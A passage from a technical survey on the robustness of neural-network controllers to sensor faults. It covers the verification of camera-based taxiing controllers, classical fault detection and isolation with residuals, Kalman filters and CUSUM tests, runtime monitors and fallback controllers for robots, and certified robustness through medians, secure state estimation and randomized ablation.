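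$$u_0 = x_c + f\,\frac{f\sin\psi+(u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi-(u-x_c)\sin\psi},$$

where $x_c$ is the middle column and f is the focal length in pixels. For a camera with a 45° field of view and images 224 pixels wide, f is about 270. A turn of 5° moves the middle of the image by 24 pixels but a point 80 pixels to one side by 26. The denominator produces this uneven shift, which is the effect of perspective, and earlier methods for rotating and shifting flat images can't represent it.

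The formula for a turning camera holds for any scene. If the camera also changes position, nearby objects move further across the image than distant ones, and a single image doesn't contain the distances. Durand and colleagues therefore assume that the relevant object is a flat one, such as a traffic sign, a road marking or a runway, and that nothing gets in front of it as the view changes. They also assume the lens distortion is known.

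They use the formula to bound each pixel with several line segments, as in the 2024 method, and pass the bounds to a standard verifier. Some networks from VNN-COMP, a competition for verification tools, were systematically weak against these changes. A classifier that detects whether a runway is visible was also vulnerable to camera motion.

### Verifying a whole taxiing run

A classifier's answer should usually stay the same when the camera moves a little, but a controller must also choose the right next action. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) analyses a complete control loop. Its network, a type called TaxiNet, steers a Cessna along a simulated runway using images from a camera on the right wing. The network reduces each image to 8 by 16 pixels, estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline in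 metres and its heading error θ in degrees, and sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Nobody can write down all the images that look like a runway, so Katz and colleagues trained a generator, a network that produces plausible runway images. Its inputs are p, θ and two more numbers that represent other variation in the scene, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

1. Connect the generator to the controller. The result is a single network with 4 inputs, whereas the controller alone has 128.
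2. Divide all combinations of p and θ into 16,384 small cells.
3. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image can cause.
4. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach at the next step.
5. Repeat the last step and check whether the aircraft can leave the runway.

Suppose the aircraft is 4 m from the centreline and points straight ahead. If the network's distance estimates from the generated images range from 3 m to 5 m, the steering angle lies between −2.2° and −3.7°. The analysis accounts for every value in that range, so the network's estimates don't have to be exact.

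The proof shows that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it, as long as its heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error starts below 10°, the aircraft gets near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. By contrast, certificates for Atari agents show only that an action stays the same.

The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 images from a single 200-metre stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day for future work. To check its coverage, they measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce. This check revealed a serious flaw in an alternative generator, which had learned to produce only the gaps between the dashes of the centreline. A proof based on that generator would have been formally correct but ignored much of the runway. The check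 can't find conditions missing from the training images. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is still no established way to model the range of images a real system might encounter.

The proof also doesn't cover a frozen camera, because the generator always draws the view from the aircraft's current position, while a frozen camera keeps showing an earlier view.

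When a camera slips by 2° on its mount, the view looks much the same as when the whole aircraft turns by 2°. The steering should change if the aircraft has turned, but not if only the camera has slipped. A certificate of unchanged steering for all turns up to 2° would therefore require the controller to ignore real heading errors of that size.

Proving that the aircraft stays on the runway avoids this conflict. If the slip adds 2° to the network's heading estimate and changes nothing else, the aircraft settles where −0.74p − 0.44 × 2 = 0, which is 1.2 m to one side of the centreline. The runway extends 10 m to either side, so the changed steering does no harm.

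Later work has made this type of analysis more precise. The basic method rounds the set of possible positions up to whole cells after each step, and the excess accumulates. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) treats several steps as one large network, which avoids rounding between them. In a taxiing test with cells twice as high and twice as wide, only the version that combined two steps could still prove safety after 3 seconds. The paper also computes the states from which image-based braking controllers are guaranteed to be safe.

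### Extending the training of game-playing agents

Oikarinen and colleagues used ℓ∞ balls in their experiments with RADIAL, but wrote that it could easily be extended to rotation and changes in colour or brightness, for example in Atari games. RADIAL's penalty requires only a lower and an upper bound on each action value, and the methods above can compute these bounds for a rotated or brightened image.

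The extension may take more work than they suggest. RADIAL's interval bounds lose the cancellation that makes brightness changes easy to bound. A developer could recover it in the first layer by combining the offset with that layer's weights, as long as no pixel reaches the cut-off. Rotation would take more computation, because the training program would have to split the range of angles and compute bounds for each piece on every image in every batch. An agent trained this way would still be worth testing, since the agents in Korkmaz's experiments had never trained against the changes that defeated them.

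### Combined changes and missing formulas

Certifying several changes together multiplies the number of pieces to check. A rotation of up to 30° either way takes 60 pieces of 1°, and Cohen and colleagues split shifts of up to one pixel along both axes into 100 pieces. Certifying every combination of the two takes 6,000 pieces, and ten steps of brightness bring the total to 60,000. At Super-DeepG's speed on MNIST, this takes almost seven minutes for one small image, even if each piece takes no longer than before. The voting method avoids this multiplication because one random draw can alter all the settings at once, but the classifier then has to recognise images with all the changes combined.

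Unlike combinations, snow and lens flare have no formula that these methods can use, and Durand and colleagues class both as more complex than any change of viewpoint they can certify. An alternative is to collect example images and certify every weighted average of them. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) does this for networks that locate objects, to model weather, motion blur and dust on the lens.

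How well this method works depends on the fault. Uniform fog mixes the clear image with plain grey, so the weighted averages of those two images are exactly the scene at every density of fog. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so covering it takes more examples. A speck of dust is harder to cover, because averaging an image with a speck on the left and one with a speck on the right gives two faint specks, never a dark one in the middle. The method can't cover camera movement, because averaging two views gives a double exposure that no camera position would produce.

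## How do control engineers detect and isolate a faulty sensor?

Control engineers find a faulty sensor by comparing its reading with a value calculated from other sensors or from a model of the system. A robustness certificate assumes that the reading is close to the true value, and the comparison checks this while the system is running. The method works well for sudden faults in systems with an accurate model, but much less well for slow drifts, biases present from the start, and camera images.

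Detection establishes that something is wrong, isolation finds which sensor is responsible, and accommodation is the response. Chow (1980), in *Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, points out that identifying the failed sensor may be enough if there is a spare to switch to. Without a spare, the controller has to keep using the faulty sensor, so it also needs an estimate of the size of the error.

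Engineers can instead make the controller insensitive to faults, but Chow warns that this reduces performance in normal conditions. The car that brakes at every reading below 80 m is an extreme example.

### Voting

The simplest check rejects readings outside a permitted range. Dai and Gao (2013), in *From model, signal to knowledge*, call this the earliest form of fault detection and say it stops working as systems become more complex. The check can't catch a range sensor frozen at an ordinary distance such as 80 m.

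Using duplicate sensors, known as hardware redundancy, allows a better check. Suppose three range sensors read 39.9, 40.2 and 80 m. The differences between pairs are 0.3, 39.8 and 40.1 m. Both large differences involve the third sensor, so a majority vote identifies it as faulty. With only two sensors, a large difference shows that one is wrong but not which.

The sensors don't have to be identical. Four accelerometers pointing in different directions measure acceleration in three dimensions, so engineers can predict any one reading from the other three and compare it with the actual reading. This single check is enough to detect a fault, but isolating the faulty accelerometer takes a second independent check, which requires a fifth accelerometer.

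*Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020) measures redundancy as the number of equations minus the number of unknowns. Its model of a battery cell has four equations and five unknowns. One sensor adds the equation needed to solve the model, and a second adds a spare one for checking, though each added sensor can also fail.

Voting relies on most sensors being right. If ice blocks two of an aircraft's three airspeed tubes in the same way, the vote rejects the healthy one.

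### Predicting a reading from a model

Analytical redundancy replaces the duplicate sensor with a calculation. If the obstacle ahead of the braking car is standing still, the speedometer predicts how quickly the range reading should fall. With a time step of T = 0.1 s and a speed of v = 20 m/s, the range falls by 2 m per step. A parity equation expresses this relationship as a residual that should be zero:

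$$r_k = y_k - y_{k-1} + T\,v_{k-1}.$$

When the range sensor freezes, $y_k$ equals $y_{k-1}$ and the residual is 2 m at every step.

The car can also predict every reading from the first one. If the reading is frozen at 80 m from the first step, the predictions are 78, 76 and 74 m, and the residuals are 2, 4 and 6 m. An alarm set at 5 m goes off on the third step.

Chow describes both residuals and a compromise between them, which corrects the prediction by a share h of the latest residual:

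$$\hat y_{k+1} = \hat y_k - T\,v_k + h\,r_k, \qquad r_k = y_k-\hat y_k.$$

Setting h = 0 gives the pure prediction, and h = 1 gives the parity equation. The table shows the residuals in metres, without noise.

| Fault in the range sensor | h = 0 | h = 0.2 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 2, 4, 6, … | 2, 3.6, 4.9, … towards 10 | 2 at every step |
| Drift of 0.1 m per step | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, … | 0.1, 0.18, 0.24, … towards 0.5 | 0.1 at every step |
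| Bias of 3 m that appears suddenly | 3 at every step | 3, 2.4, 1.9, … towards 0 | 3 once, then 0 |
| Bias of 3 m present from the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with h = 0, the drift takes 51 steps to cross the 5 m line, which is far too late for a car that starts 80 m from the obstacle. After 2.6 s the reading reaches 30 m while the true distance is 27.4 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

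Comparing a sensor's readings with predictions does not reveal a bias that was present from the start. If the true distance is 80 m and the sensor reads 83 m, the prediction also starts from 83 m, and the reading and the prediction decrease together.

The pure prediction shows each of the other faults at least as clearly as the alternatives, but it also accumulates speedometer errors. If the speedometer reads 5% too high, the prediction falls by 2.1 m per step instead of 2 m. The residual then grows by 0.1 m per step, exactly as it does when the range sensor drifts, so this residual can't isolate the fault.

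The model itself may be wrong. For example, a healthy sensor looks frozen if the obstacle is a car moving at the same speed. Chow therefore recommends basing the checks on the relationships that are known most accurately. In an aircraft, acceleration is the rate of change of velocity by definition, while the formulas that relate it to aerodynamic forces come from measurements and can be quite inaccurate.

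### How large a residual is too large?

In a real system the residual is never exactly zero, so an engineer must set a threshold. A Kalman filter calculates how large the residual should normally be. Its residual, called the innovation γ, has variance V = P + R, where P is the variance of the prediction error and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. The filter corrects its prediction by a fraction P/V of the innovation. If P is 0.2 m² and R is 0.8 m², then V is 1 m² and the fraction is 0.2, as in the middle column of the table.

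Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, uses the squared innovation divided by its variance to measure how well such a filter is tracking. For several sensors together, this is

$$\gamma^{\mathsf T} V^{-1}\gamma.$$

If the noise follows a bell curve and nothing is wrong, this number has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are sensors. For one sensor, it exceeds 6.63 by chance in 1% of steps. At ten readings per second, a threshold of 6.63 gives a false alarm every 10 seconds on average, while a threshold of 23.9 gives one every 28 hours.

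A higher threshold delays the alarm. Without noise, the frozen sensor produces values of 4, 13, 23.8 and 34.9 in its first four steps, so the lower threshold triggers the alarm on the second step and the higher one on the fourth, after the car has travelled another 4 m. Every threshold involves a trade-off, because a fast detector is necessarily sensitive to noise, as Chow notes.

Willsky mentions persistence tests as a common way to reduce false alarms. If the alarm requires three values in a row above 6.63, false alarms are about as rare as with the higher threshold, and the frozen sensor still triggers the alarm on the fourth step. A single wild reading, perhaps from a passing bird, no longer triggers it.

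### Slow faults

With the drifting range sensor, the innovation settles at 0.5 m, which is well within the noise. A cumulative-sum test adds up such small deviations:

$$S_k = \max(0,\ S_{k-1}+\gamma_k-\kappa).$$

The allowance κ is usually half the shift the engineer wants to detect, so 0.25 m here. In a healthy system the sum keeps falling back to zero. Under the drift it rises by about 0.25 m per step until it crosses a threshold H. A second sum with the sign of γ reversed detects readings that are too short.

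The table shows the effect of the threshold. The false-alarm rates come from a standard approximation for one sum, and the delays ignore noise.

| Threshold H | Average time between false alarms | Time to detect the drift | Sensor error by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 14 seconds | 2.8 s | 2.8 m |
| 10 m | 3.5 minutes | 4.8 s | 4.8 m |
| 20 m | 9 hours | 8.8 s | 8.8 m |

Each extra second of delay makes false alarms much rarer, which suits a machine that runs for hours while a sensor slowly ages. Waiting longer doesn't help the car 80 m from the obstacle, because even the fastest of these alarms comes just after the point where the car starts to brake.

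### Finding the faulty sensor

An observer is a model that runs alongside the machine and corrects itself with the sensor readings. Dai and Gao give its general linear form:

$$\hat x_{k+1}=A\hat x_k+Bu_k+L\,(y_k-C\hat x_k).$$

Here $\hat x$ is the estimated state, u is the command and y contains the readings. The matrices A, B and C describe the machine, and L determines how strongly the readings correct the estimate. A Kalman filter is an observer that calculates L from the noise.

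To isolate a fault, an engineer can run several observers, each of which leaves out a different sensor. If the radar is faulty, every observer except the one without the radar should raise an alarm. The table shows what happens in a car with a radar, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a speedometer.

| Fault | Without radar | Without lidar | Without speedometer |
|---|---|---|---|
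| Radar freezes | quiet | alarm | alarm |
| Lidar freezes | alarm | quiet | alarm |
| Speedometer reads 5% too high | alarm | alarm | quiet |
| Radar reads 3 m too long from the start | quiet | quiet | alarm |
| Radar and lidar freeze together | alarm | alarm | quiet |

The fourth row shows that a second range sensor can reveal the bias that the prediction missed. It doesn't isolate the faulty sensor, because a lidar that always read 3 m too short would give the same pattern. The last row is worse because the radar and lidar fail from a common cause and still agree with each other, so the pattern points to the healthy speedometer.

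*Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite arrangement, in which each residual responds to only one fault. Each residual is also designed to equal the size of that fault, which a controller needs to know if it has no spare sensor.

Willsky explains a method that needs only one Kalman filter, the generalised likelihood ratio. Each kind of fault leaves its own pattern in the innovations, called a signature. With h = 0.2, a sudden bias of 1 m has the signature ρ = 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. When V = 1, the estimated size of the fault and the evidence for it are

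$$\hat\nu=\frac{\sum_j\rho_j\gamma_j}{\sum_j\rho_j^2}, \qquad \ell=\frac{\big(\sum_j\rho_j\gamma_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\rho_j^2}.$$

For innovations of 3, 2.4 and 1.92 m, the estimated size is 3 m and the evidence is 18.4, while the largest single squared innovation is 9. The program repeats this calculation for every kind of fault and every possible starting time, usually within a sliding window to limit the work. Waiting longer before judging a possible starting time gathers more evidence but slows the response.

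### Learning the residuals from data

Some machines are too complicated to describe with an accurate model. For these, Ghanipoor, Murguia and colleagues (2025) train one recurrent network per sensor in *Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees*. They take recordings of healthy operation, add an artificial error to one sensor's readings and train that sensor's network to output the error, so they need no recordings of real faults.

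The networks' structure limits how much a fault f in any other sensor can change the output $r_i$:

$$\lVert\Delta r_i\rVert \le \sqrt{\gamma_i/q_i}\;\lVert f\rVert.$$

The designer chooses $\gamma_i$ and $q_i$. If their ratio is 0.01, at most a tenth of another sensor's error reaches the network's output. The theory also gives only an upper limit on the response to a fault in the network's own sensor, so a strong response is possible but not guaranteed. A small output in healthy operation isn't guaranteed either, because it depends on the training, and unfamiliar driving conditions could cause a false alarm.

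On a simulated vehicle suspension with four sensors, the networks estimated artificial faults of up to 0.1 with average errors between 0.004 and 0.009 across 1,000 test sets. The faults were smooth waves like those in training. Ghanipoor and colleagues leave the choice of alarm threshold to others, so they report no false-alarm rates or detection delays.

### A monitor for a walking robot

*When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026) applies diagnosis directly to a learned policy that makes Go2, a simulated four-legged robot, walk. Adding a constant 0.3 radians per second to one gyroscope reading prevented the robot from walking in all 16 test episodes. The paper's diagnostic monitor doesn't need access to the policy's network.

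1. Fit a simple model to the policy's actions, consisting of a regular gait plus a sum of corrections, with one term for each sensor input.
2. Record the normal size of these corrections at each phase of the stride.
3. When a joint's correction strays more than two standard deviations from normal, add up how much each sensor contributed to the excess.
4. Replace the reading of the sensor with the highest total by its normal value at that phase. If the reading barely changes during a stride, estimate a bias and subtract it instead.

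The table compares methods of choosing which sensor to repair.

| Method | Faults identified, out of 37 | Episodes with successful walking, out of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 259 |
| Largest deviation from normal readings | 8 | 248 |
| Boosted trees, a less transparent model of the policy | 5 | 277 |
| Gradients, which require access to the network | 33 | 408 |
| The monitor, using earlier faulty runs | 27 | 429 |
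| The monitor, during the same run | – | 382 |
| Correct sensor given | 37 | 451 |

Only the monitor that works during the same run has to both detect and locate the fault. It raised no alarm in 64 fault-free episodes, but it missed the fault in 186 of the 640 faulty ones. When it did respond, it was usually after 5.5 seconds, the earliest time its rules allowed, so it cannot help a robot that falls in the first few seconds.

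The boosted trees predicted the policy's normal actions as accurately as the monitor's own model, but they identified only 5 faults. A model that fits healthy data well may therefore be little help in diagnosing faults.

Ziegler and colleagues chose ten of the faults after seeing how well an early version of the monitor handled them. On the nine of these used in the repair tests, the share of episodes with successful walking rose from 32% to 76%. On the other eleven faults it rose from 47% to 60%, which is probably a better guide to new faults. All the tests were in simulation.

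### Policies that adapt to faults

Fault-tolerant reinforcement learning trains the policy to handle faults without a separate diagnosis. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) calls the classical sequence of detection, isolation and switching brittle, because each fault needs its own signature and there are soon too many combinations of faults. Its method trains a policy for thruster faults and gives the true fault only to the network that estimates future reward. The robot doesn't need that network after training.

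Most such work concerns actuators, the motors and thrusters that carry out commands. *FT-WBC* (2026) trains a network to estimate the probability that each of a legged robot's 12 leg joints has failed, and gives these to the policy. *CAPABLE* (2026) leaves a vision-language-action model unchanged and trains a second policy to adjust the model's arm commands by up to 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1. The second policy infers the fault from the robot's recent movements.

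These results may not carry over to sensors. When a motor weakens, healthy sensors show that the robot is moving less than it should, but when a sensor fails, the policy has to infer the fault from readings that include the false one.

*Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) tests trained agents with a slipping elbow joint and with a frozen shoulder position sensor. Before any retraining, a trained SAC agent had an average return of −3.0 with the slipping joint and −47.9 with the frozen sensor, compared with −24.3 and −50.3 for an agent with a newly initialised network. With the frozen sensor, the trained agent therefore did barely better than an untrained one. PPO agents adapted best to the frozen sensor when the researchers discarded the old network and started again.

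### Switching to a fallback controller

Engineers can also take control away from the learned policy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the Simplex design, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. This fallback controller only has to keep the machine safe, not finish the task.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) writes the switch as

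$$u_t=\begin{cases}u_t^{\text{nom}} & \text{if } u_t^{\text{nom}} \text{ is admissible},\\ u_t^{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The monitor predicts where the planned command $u_t^{\text{nom}}$ would lead. If the result is unsafe or makes the mission impossible, the car slows down and follows its lane.

A monitor of this kind can fail along with the sensor. If the range reading freezes at 80 m, the prediction also starts from 80 m, and the monitor lets the car keep going. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that one sensing failure can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback. The switch therefore needs a residual test as well, and the fallback must not depend on the faulty sensor.

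The alarm must also come in time. Suppose a car's range reading freezes at 34 m, just before the car should brake. An alarm with a 5 m threshold goes off three steps later, when the true distance is 28 m. The car needs 30 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s even if it brakes immediately.

If the designer raises the normal braking threshold from 30 m to 36 m, the car can stop in time after any freeze. A reading frozen below 36 m makes the car brake, and one frozen at 36 m or more leaves the car at least 30 m from the obstacle when the alarm goes off. With the detector, the design needs only 6 m of extra margin, compared with a radius of 50 m for the ε-ball that covered a freeze. This works because the alarm limits how large an error can grow unnoticed, but only if the obstacle is standing still, the speedometer is right and the prediction began from a correct reading.

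False alarms also cause problems because every unnecessary intervention makes the system less available, as *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) notes. A car that stopped every 10 seconds would be dangerous to the traffic behind it.

### Why camera images are harder

All these methods need something to compare the reading with. A range sensor's reading is one number, which can be predicted from the speed. An 84-by-84 image has 7,056 numbers, which depend on the shape, colour and movement of everything in view. If a model predicts them badly, the residuals are large even when the camera is working properly, so the threshold has to be high and small faults go undetected.

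Voting is also difficult, because two healthy cameras in different places produce different images. A program can check the quality of each image, as in the restoration tests in *LIBERO-MAX*. But that program examines each image independently, so it would not detect a frozen camera that keeps sending the same sharp picture. Comparing successive raw images easily catches exact copies, because random noise normally changes at least a few pixels. This comparison misses a leaf on the lens, because most of the picture still changes as usual.

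Engineers can more easily check what the perception software extracts from the image, such as the distance to the car ahead, against the equations of motion. However, a wrong distance might come from a dirty lens, an unusual scene or the software.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses such extracted quantities in the driving simulator CARLA. It uses data to estimate which true states could have produced the software's output, then corrects the output to keep the car safe. All 54 test drives were safe with perfect perception, 9 with the learned perception alone, and 42 with the correction. In the remaining 12, the true state lay outside the estimated set, so the method's safety proof no longer applied.

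## What can be guaranteed when a faulty reading may take any value?

Even if a faulty reading may take any value, a program can guarantee a good estimate as long as enough of the other readings are right, usually more than half. These guarantees assume a limit on the number of wrong inputs, rather than on the size of each error as an ε-ball does. They can cover a sensor frozen at 80 m as easily as one off by 2 m, but most of them fail when one cause disables several sensors together.

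### The median and its breakdown point

Suppose three range sensors read 40, 41 and 90 m. The mean is 57 m, and the median, the middle value, is 41 m. If the third sensor reads 9,000 m instead, the mean rises to 3,027 m but the median is still 41 m.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the share of readings that must be faulty before the error can be arbitrarily large. A single faulty reading can make the error of a mean arbitrarily large, however many readings there are, so the mean's breakdown point is 0. The median has a breakdown point of one half.

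If more than half of the readings are healthy, the median lies between the lowest and highest healthy readings, because otherwise more than half of all the readings would be on one side of it. If two of the three sensors fail at 90 m, however, the readings are 40, 90 and 90 m, and the median is 90 m. Tolerating q faulty sensors therefore takes 2q + 1 sensors.

A median can also keep the input error within the bound that a norm-bounded certificate assumes. If healthy sensors are accurate to within 1 m and at most one of the three is faulty, the median is within 1 m of the true distance. A certificate with a radius of 1 m then holds whatever the faulty sensor reads.

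### The median of overlapping plans

Some robot policies already produce several estimates of each action. They predict a short sequence of actions from each observation, carry out the first few and then predict again, so the sequences overlap. The usual way to combine the estimates is a weighted mean. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) replaces the mean with the median of each action component, which takes one line of code and no retraining.

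In one simulated task, an arm puts a can into a bin. Its controller makes a new prediction every second step, and seven or eight of these predictions cover each step. Jiang blanked the camera frames for some of every seven predictions, as a camera driver might when an image arrives late.

| Blank frames per seven predictions | Success with the mean | Success with the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
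| 2 | 0.510 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.120 | 0.185 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

With two blank frames, the median recovered 37% of the lost success. The recovery was only partial because a policy that receives a blank image often proposes a wrong action within the range of the healthy proposals. For example, if five healthy predictions for a joint are 1°, 2°, 3°, 4° and 5°, and two faulty ones are both 1°, the median falls from 3° to 2°. With three blank frames in seven, the guarantee sometimes fails, because eight consecutive predictions can include four faulty ones.

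The median did better against deliberate attacks on two of every seven predictions, recovering 75% to 82% of the loss. Recovery stayed in that range when Jiang gave the attacker ten times as many optimisation steps. An image encoder trained to resist adversarial patches recovered at most 13% under the same attack. That training used patches in the scene, so the comparison doesn't show how well training against this attack would have worked.

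Brief camera freezes lowered the policy's success rate by at most 0.08, even without the median. During a long freeze, however, healthy predictions are no longer the majority once four in a row are faulty, because all the predictions come from the same camera. At ten steps per second, that takes 0.8 s.

### Recovering the state from different sensors

The median needs several estimates of the same quantity. Secure state estimation extends the idea to sensors that measure different quantities, as long as equations of motion connect them. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, study the linear system

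$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+a_t.$$

Here x is the state, u is the known command, y contains the readings and a contains their errors. At most s sensors are faulty. The set of faulty sensors does not change over time, but their errors can have any size and pattern. A system is observable if its readings over several steps determine the state. Without noise, a program can recover the state exactly if and only if the system stays observable no matter which 2s sensors are removed.

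The reason takes four steps.

1. Suppose two different states could both explain the readings, each with at most s faulty sensors.
2. The two explanations together blame at most 2s sensors. All the others are healthy in both.
3. Those other sensors would then give the same readings for two different states, so the system would not be observable without the 2s sensors. The condition rules this out.
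4. Conversely, if the system is not observable without some 2s sensors, the remaining sensors can't distinguish certain pairs of states. Half of the 2s sensors can then report what they would read in one state, and half what they would read in the other. Nothing in the readings shows which half is faulty.

This explains why the car with a radar, a lidar and a speedometer couldn't tell whether the radar read 3 m too long or the lidar 3 m too short. Without the radar and the lidar, the speedometer can't determine the distance, so the system can't tolerate even one arbitrary fault. A third range sensor would solve the problem. If the obstacle is stationary, the original three sensors are enough to recover the speed, because successive readings from either range sensor also give the speed.

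The system must stay observable after any 2s sensors are removed because engineers don't know which s sensors have failed. If they knew, it would only have to stay observable without those s. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) shows that the problem is equivalent to correcting errors in a coded message. Recovery is impossible once half of the sensors are faulty, since removing 2s sensors then leaves none. Checking the condition can take a lot of computation. With 20 sensors and s = 3, there are 38,760 ways to remove six.

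*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) points out that exact recovery is possible only without noise. With noise, a program can only bound the error, and the bound may be too wide to be useful. If range readings are accurate to within 1 m, a speed calculated from two readings 0.1 s apart can be wrong by 20 m/s, even though the system counts as observable.

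*A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves that the same condition applies to differentially flat nonlinear systems, in which the state and the commands can be calculated from certain outputs and how they change over time. The four steps don't depend on linearity, but the condition is harder to check because it no longer reduces to a standard matrix calculation. For a camera, there is usually no equation that predicts the image from the state, so neural networks need another approach.

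### Voting over random subsets

A network can vote over many small subsets of its inputs, so that a few faulty inputs spoil only some of the votes. Suppose the braking car has nine range sensors and its network votes once for each of the 84 possible groups of three. A faulty sensor belongs to 28 groups. If at least 71 groups vote to brake when all sensors are healthy, at least 43, a majority, still do so when one is faulty. Two faulty sensors affect 49 groups, more than half, so no certificate is possible. Smaller groups tolerate more faults, but each vote then relies on less information.

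Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, apply this idea to image classifiers. Their method keeps k random pixels out of d, hides the rest and classifies what remains. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the most common answer. If ρ pixels are faulty, the probability that a sample contains at least one of them is

$$\Delta = 1-\binom{d-\rho}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k}.$$

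No answer's share of the vote can change by more than Δ, so the faults cannot change the leading answer if its share exceeds 0.5 + Δ. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, if 8 pixels are faulty and 45 are kept, Δ is 0.38, so the leading answer needs more than 88% of the vote.

The last column of the table gives the largest number of faulty pixels for which the method certified the correct answer on at least half of the test images. Each certificate has 95% confidence.

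| Images | Pixels kept | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, voting | Faulty pixels covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 |

The network also needs to know which pixels are hidden. Levine and Feizi give it each pixel's brightness v and 1 − v, and use two zeros for a hidden pixel so that the network can't mistake it for a black one. A competing method filled the hidden pixels with random values and covered only 4 faulty pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet.

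Later work has improved the certificates, but they still trade off against accuracy. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) derives a nearly optimal bound for randomized ablation, so large further gains would require information about the particular network. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) introduces a different classifier, Box-NN, which gives better certificates for most numbers of faulty pixels on two simple datasets.

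These certificates cover a few dead pixels, but not fog or a change in brightness, both of which alter nearly every pixel. Like ℓ2 certificates, they also conflict with the agent's need to respond to small objects, since a certificate for any four faulty pixels covers erasing a white ball of 2 by 2 pixels.

### Patches and whole sensors

Mud on a lens covers neighbouring pixels, which makes it easier to handle than the same number of scattered errors. Suppose a network classifies an 84-by-84 image from 84 vertical strips, each 12 pixels wide, with one starting at each column and wrapping around at the edge. Each strip votes for an action. A 10-by-10 patch of mud touches only 21 strips, so it can change at most 21 votes. If 64 strips vote for one action and 20 for another on the clean image, the first action still wins at least 43 to 41, wherever the mud is and whatever it looks like.

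To guarantee the result against any 100 faulty pixels in such an image, randomized ablation could keep at most 48 pixels per sample, even if every vote were correct. The strips do better because they rely on the mud being in one place, though each vote still uses only a seventh of the image.

Other patch defences cover part of the image with a mask, try many mask positions and compare the network's outputs. Jiang points out that this multiplies the number of times the network must run, which is especially burdensome for policies that already run it several times per decision. No patch certificate can recover what the mud hides. If a pedestrian fits inside the patch, the images of the street with and without the pedestrian differ only within that patch, so a policy can't be certified both to brake in one and to drive on in the other.

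*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) handles systems with several kinds of sensor by sampling each kind separately, for instance some pixels from a camera image and some from a lidar's depth image. Its certificate allows a certain number of faulty pixels in each. MMCert outperformed an extended version of randomized ablation at recognising roads and emotions. But if the whole camera image is wrong, every sample contains faulty pixels and MMCert can't certify anything. As in secure state estimation, a system can tolerate one arbitrarily faulty sensor only if the remaining sensors still determine the right action after any two are removed. Three sensors are enough if each can determine the action alone, and with four or more, the remaining ones may determine it jointly.

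Sampling also works badly when the answer depends on a combination of clues. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tested this kind of sampling on memes that are hateful only because of how the picture and text combine. If a sample has a 30% chance of keeping the key part of each, it keeps both only 9% of the time. The paper's own method adds noise to the picture instead of hiding parts of it. This preserves the combination, but the guarantee again covers only picture errors of limited size.

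### A guarantee for the whole task

Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, ask how inaccurate a sensor can become before a policy's average result falls too far. They use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model that gives the probability Z(o | a, s) of each observation o after action a leads to state s. If $Z_0$ is the designer's sensor model and V is the policy's expected total reward, they look for the largest δ such that

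$$V(Z_0)-V(Z)\le \text{allowed loss}\quad\text{whenever every } |Z(o\mid a,s)-Z_0(o\mid a,s)|\le\delta.$$

Suppose a rover can take a short route, which sand blocks half the time, or a long one that is always open. It takes the short route when its sensor reports firm ground. A false report of sand only delays the rover, but a false report of firm ground leaves it stuck. If the sensor is right 90% of the time, the rover's probability of arriving is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95%. If the designer accepts a probability of 85%, the sensor's accuracy may fall to 70%, so δ is 0.2.

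For larger problems, the program finds δ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, which works because a larger δ can only make the worst case worse. The largest reported problem used a model with 1.5 million states and took about half an hour.

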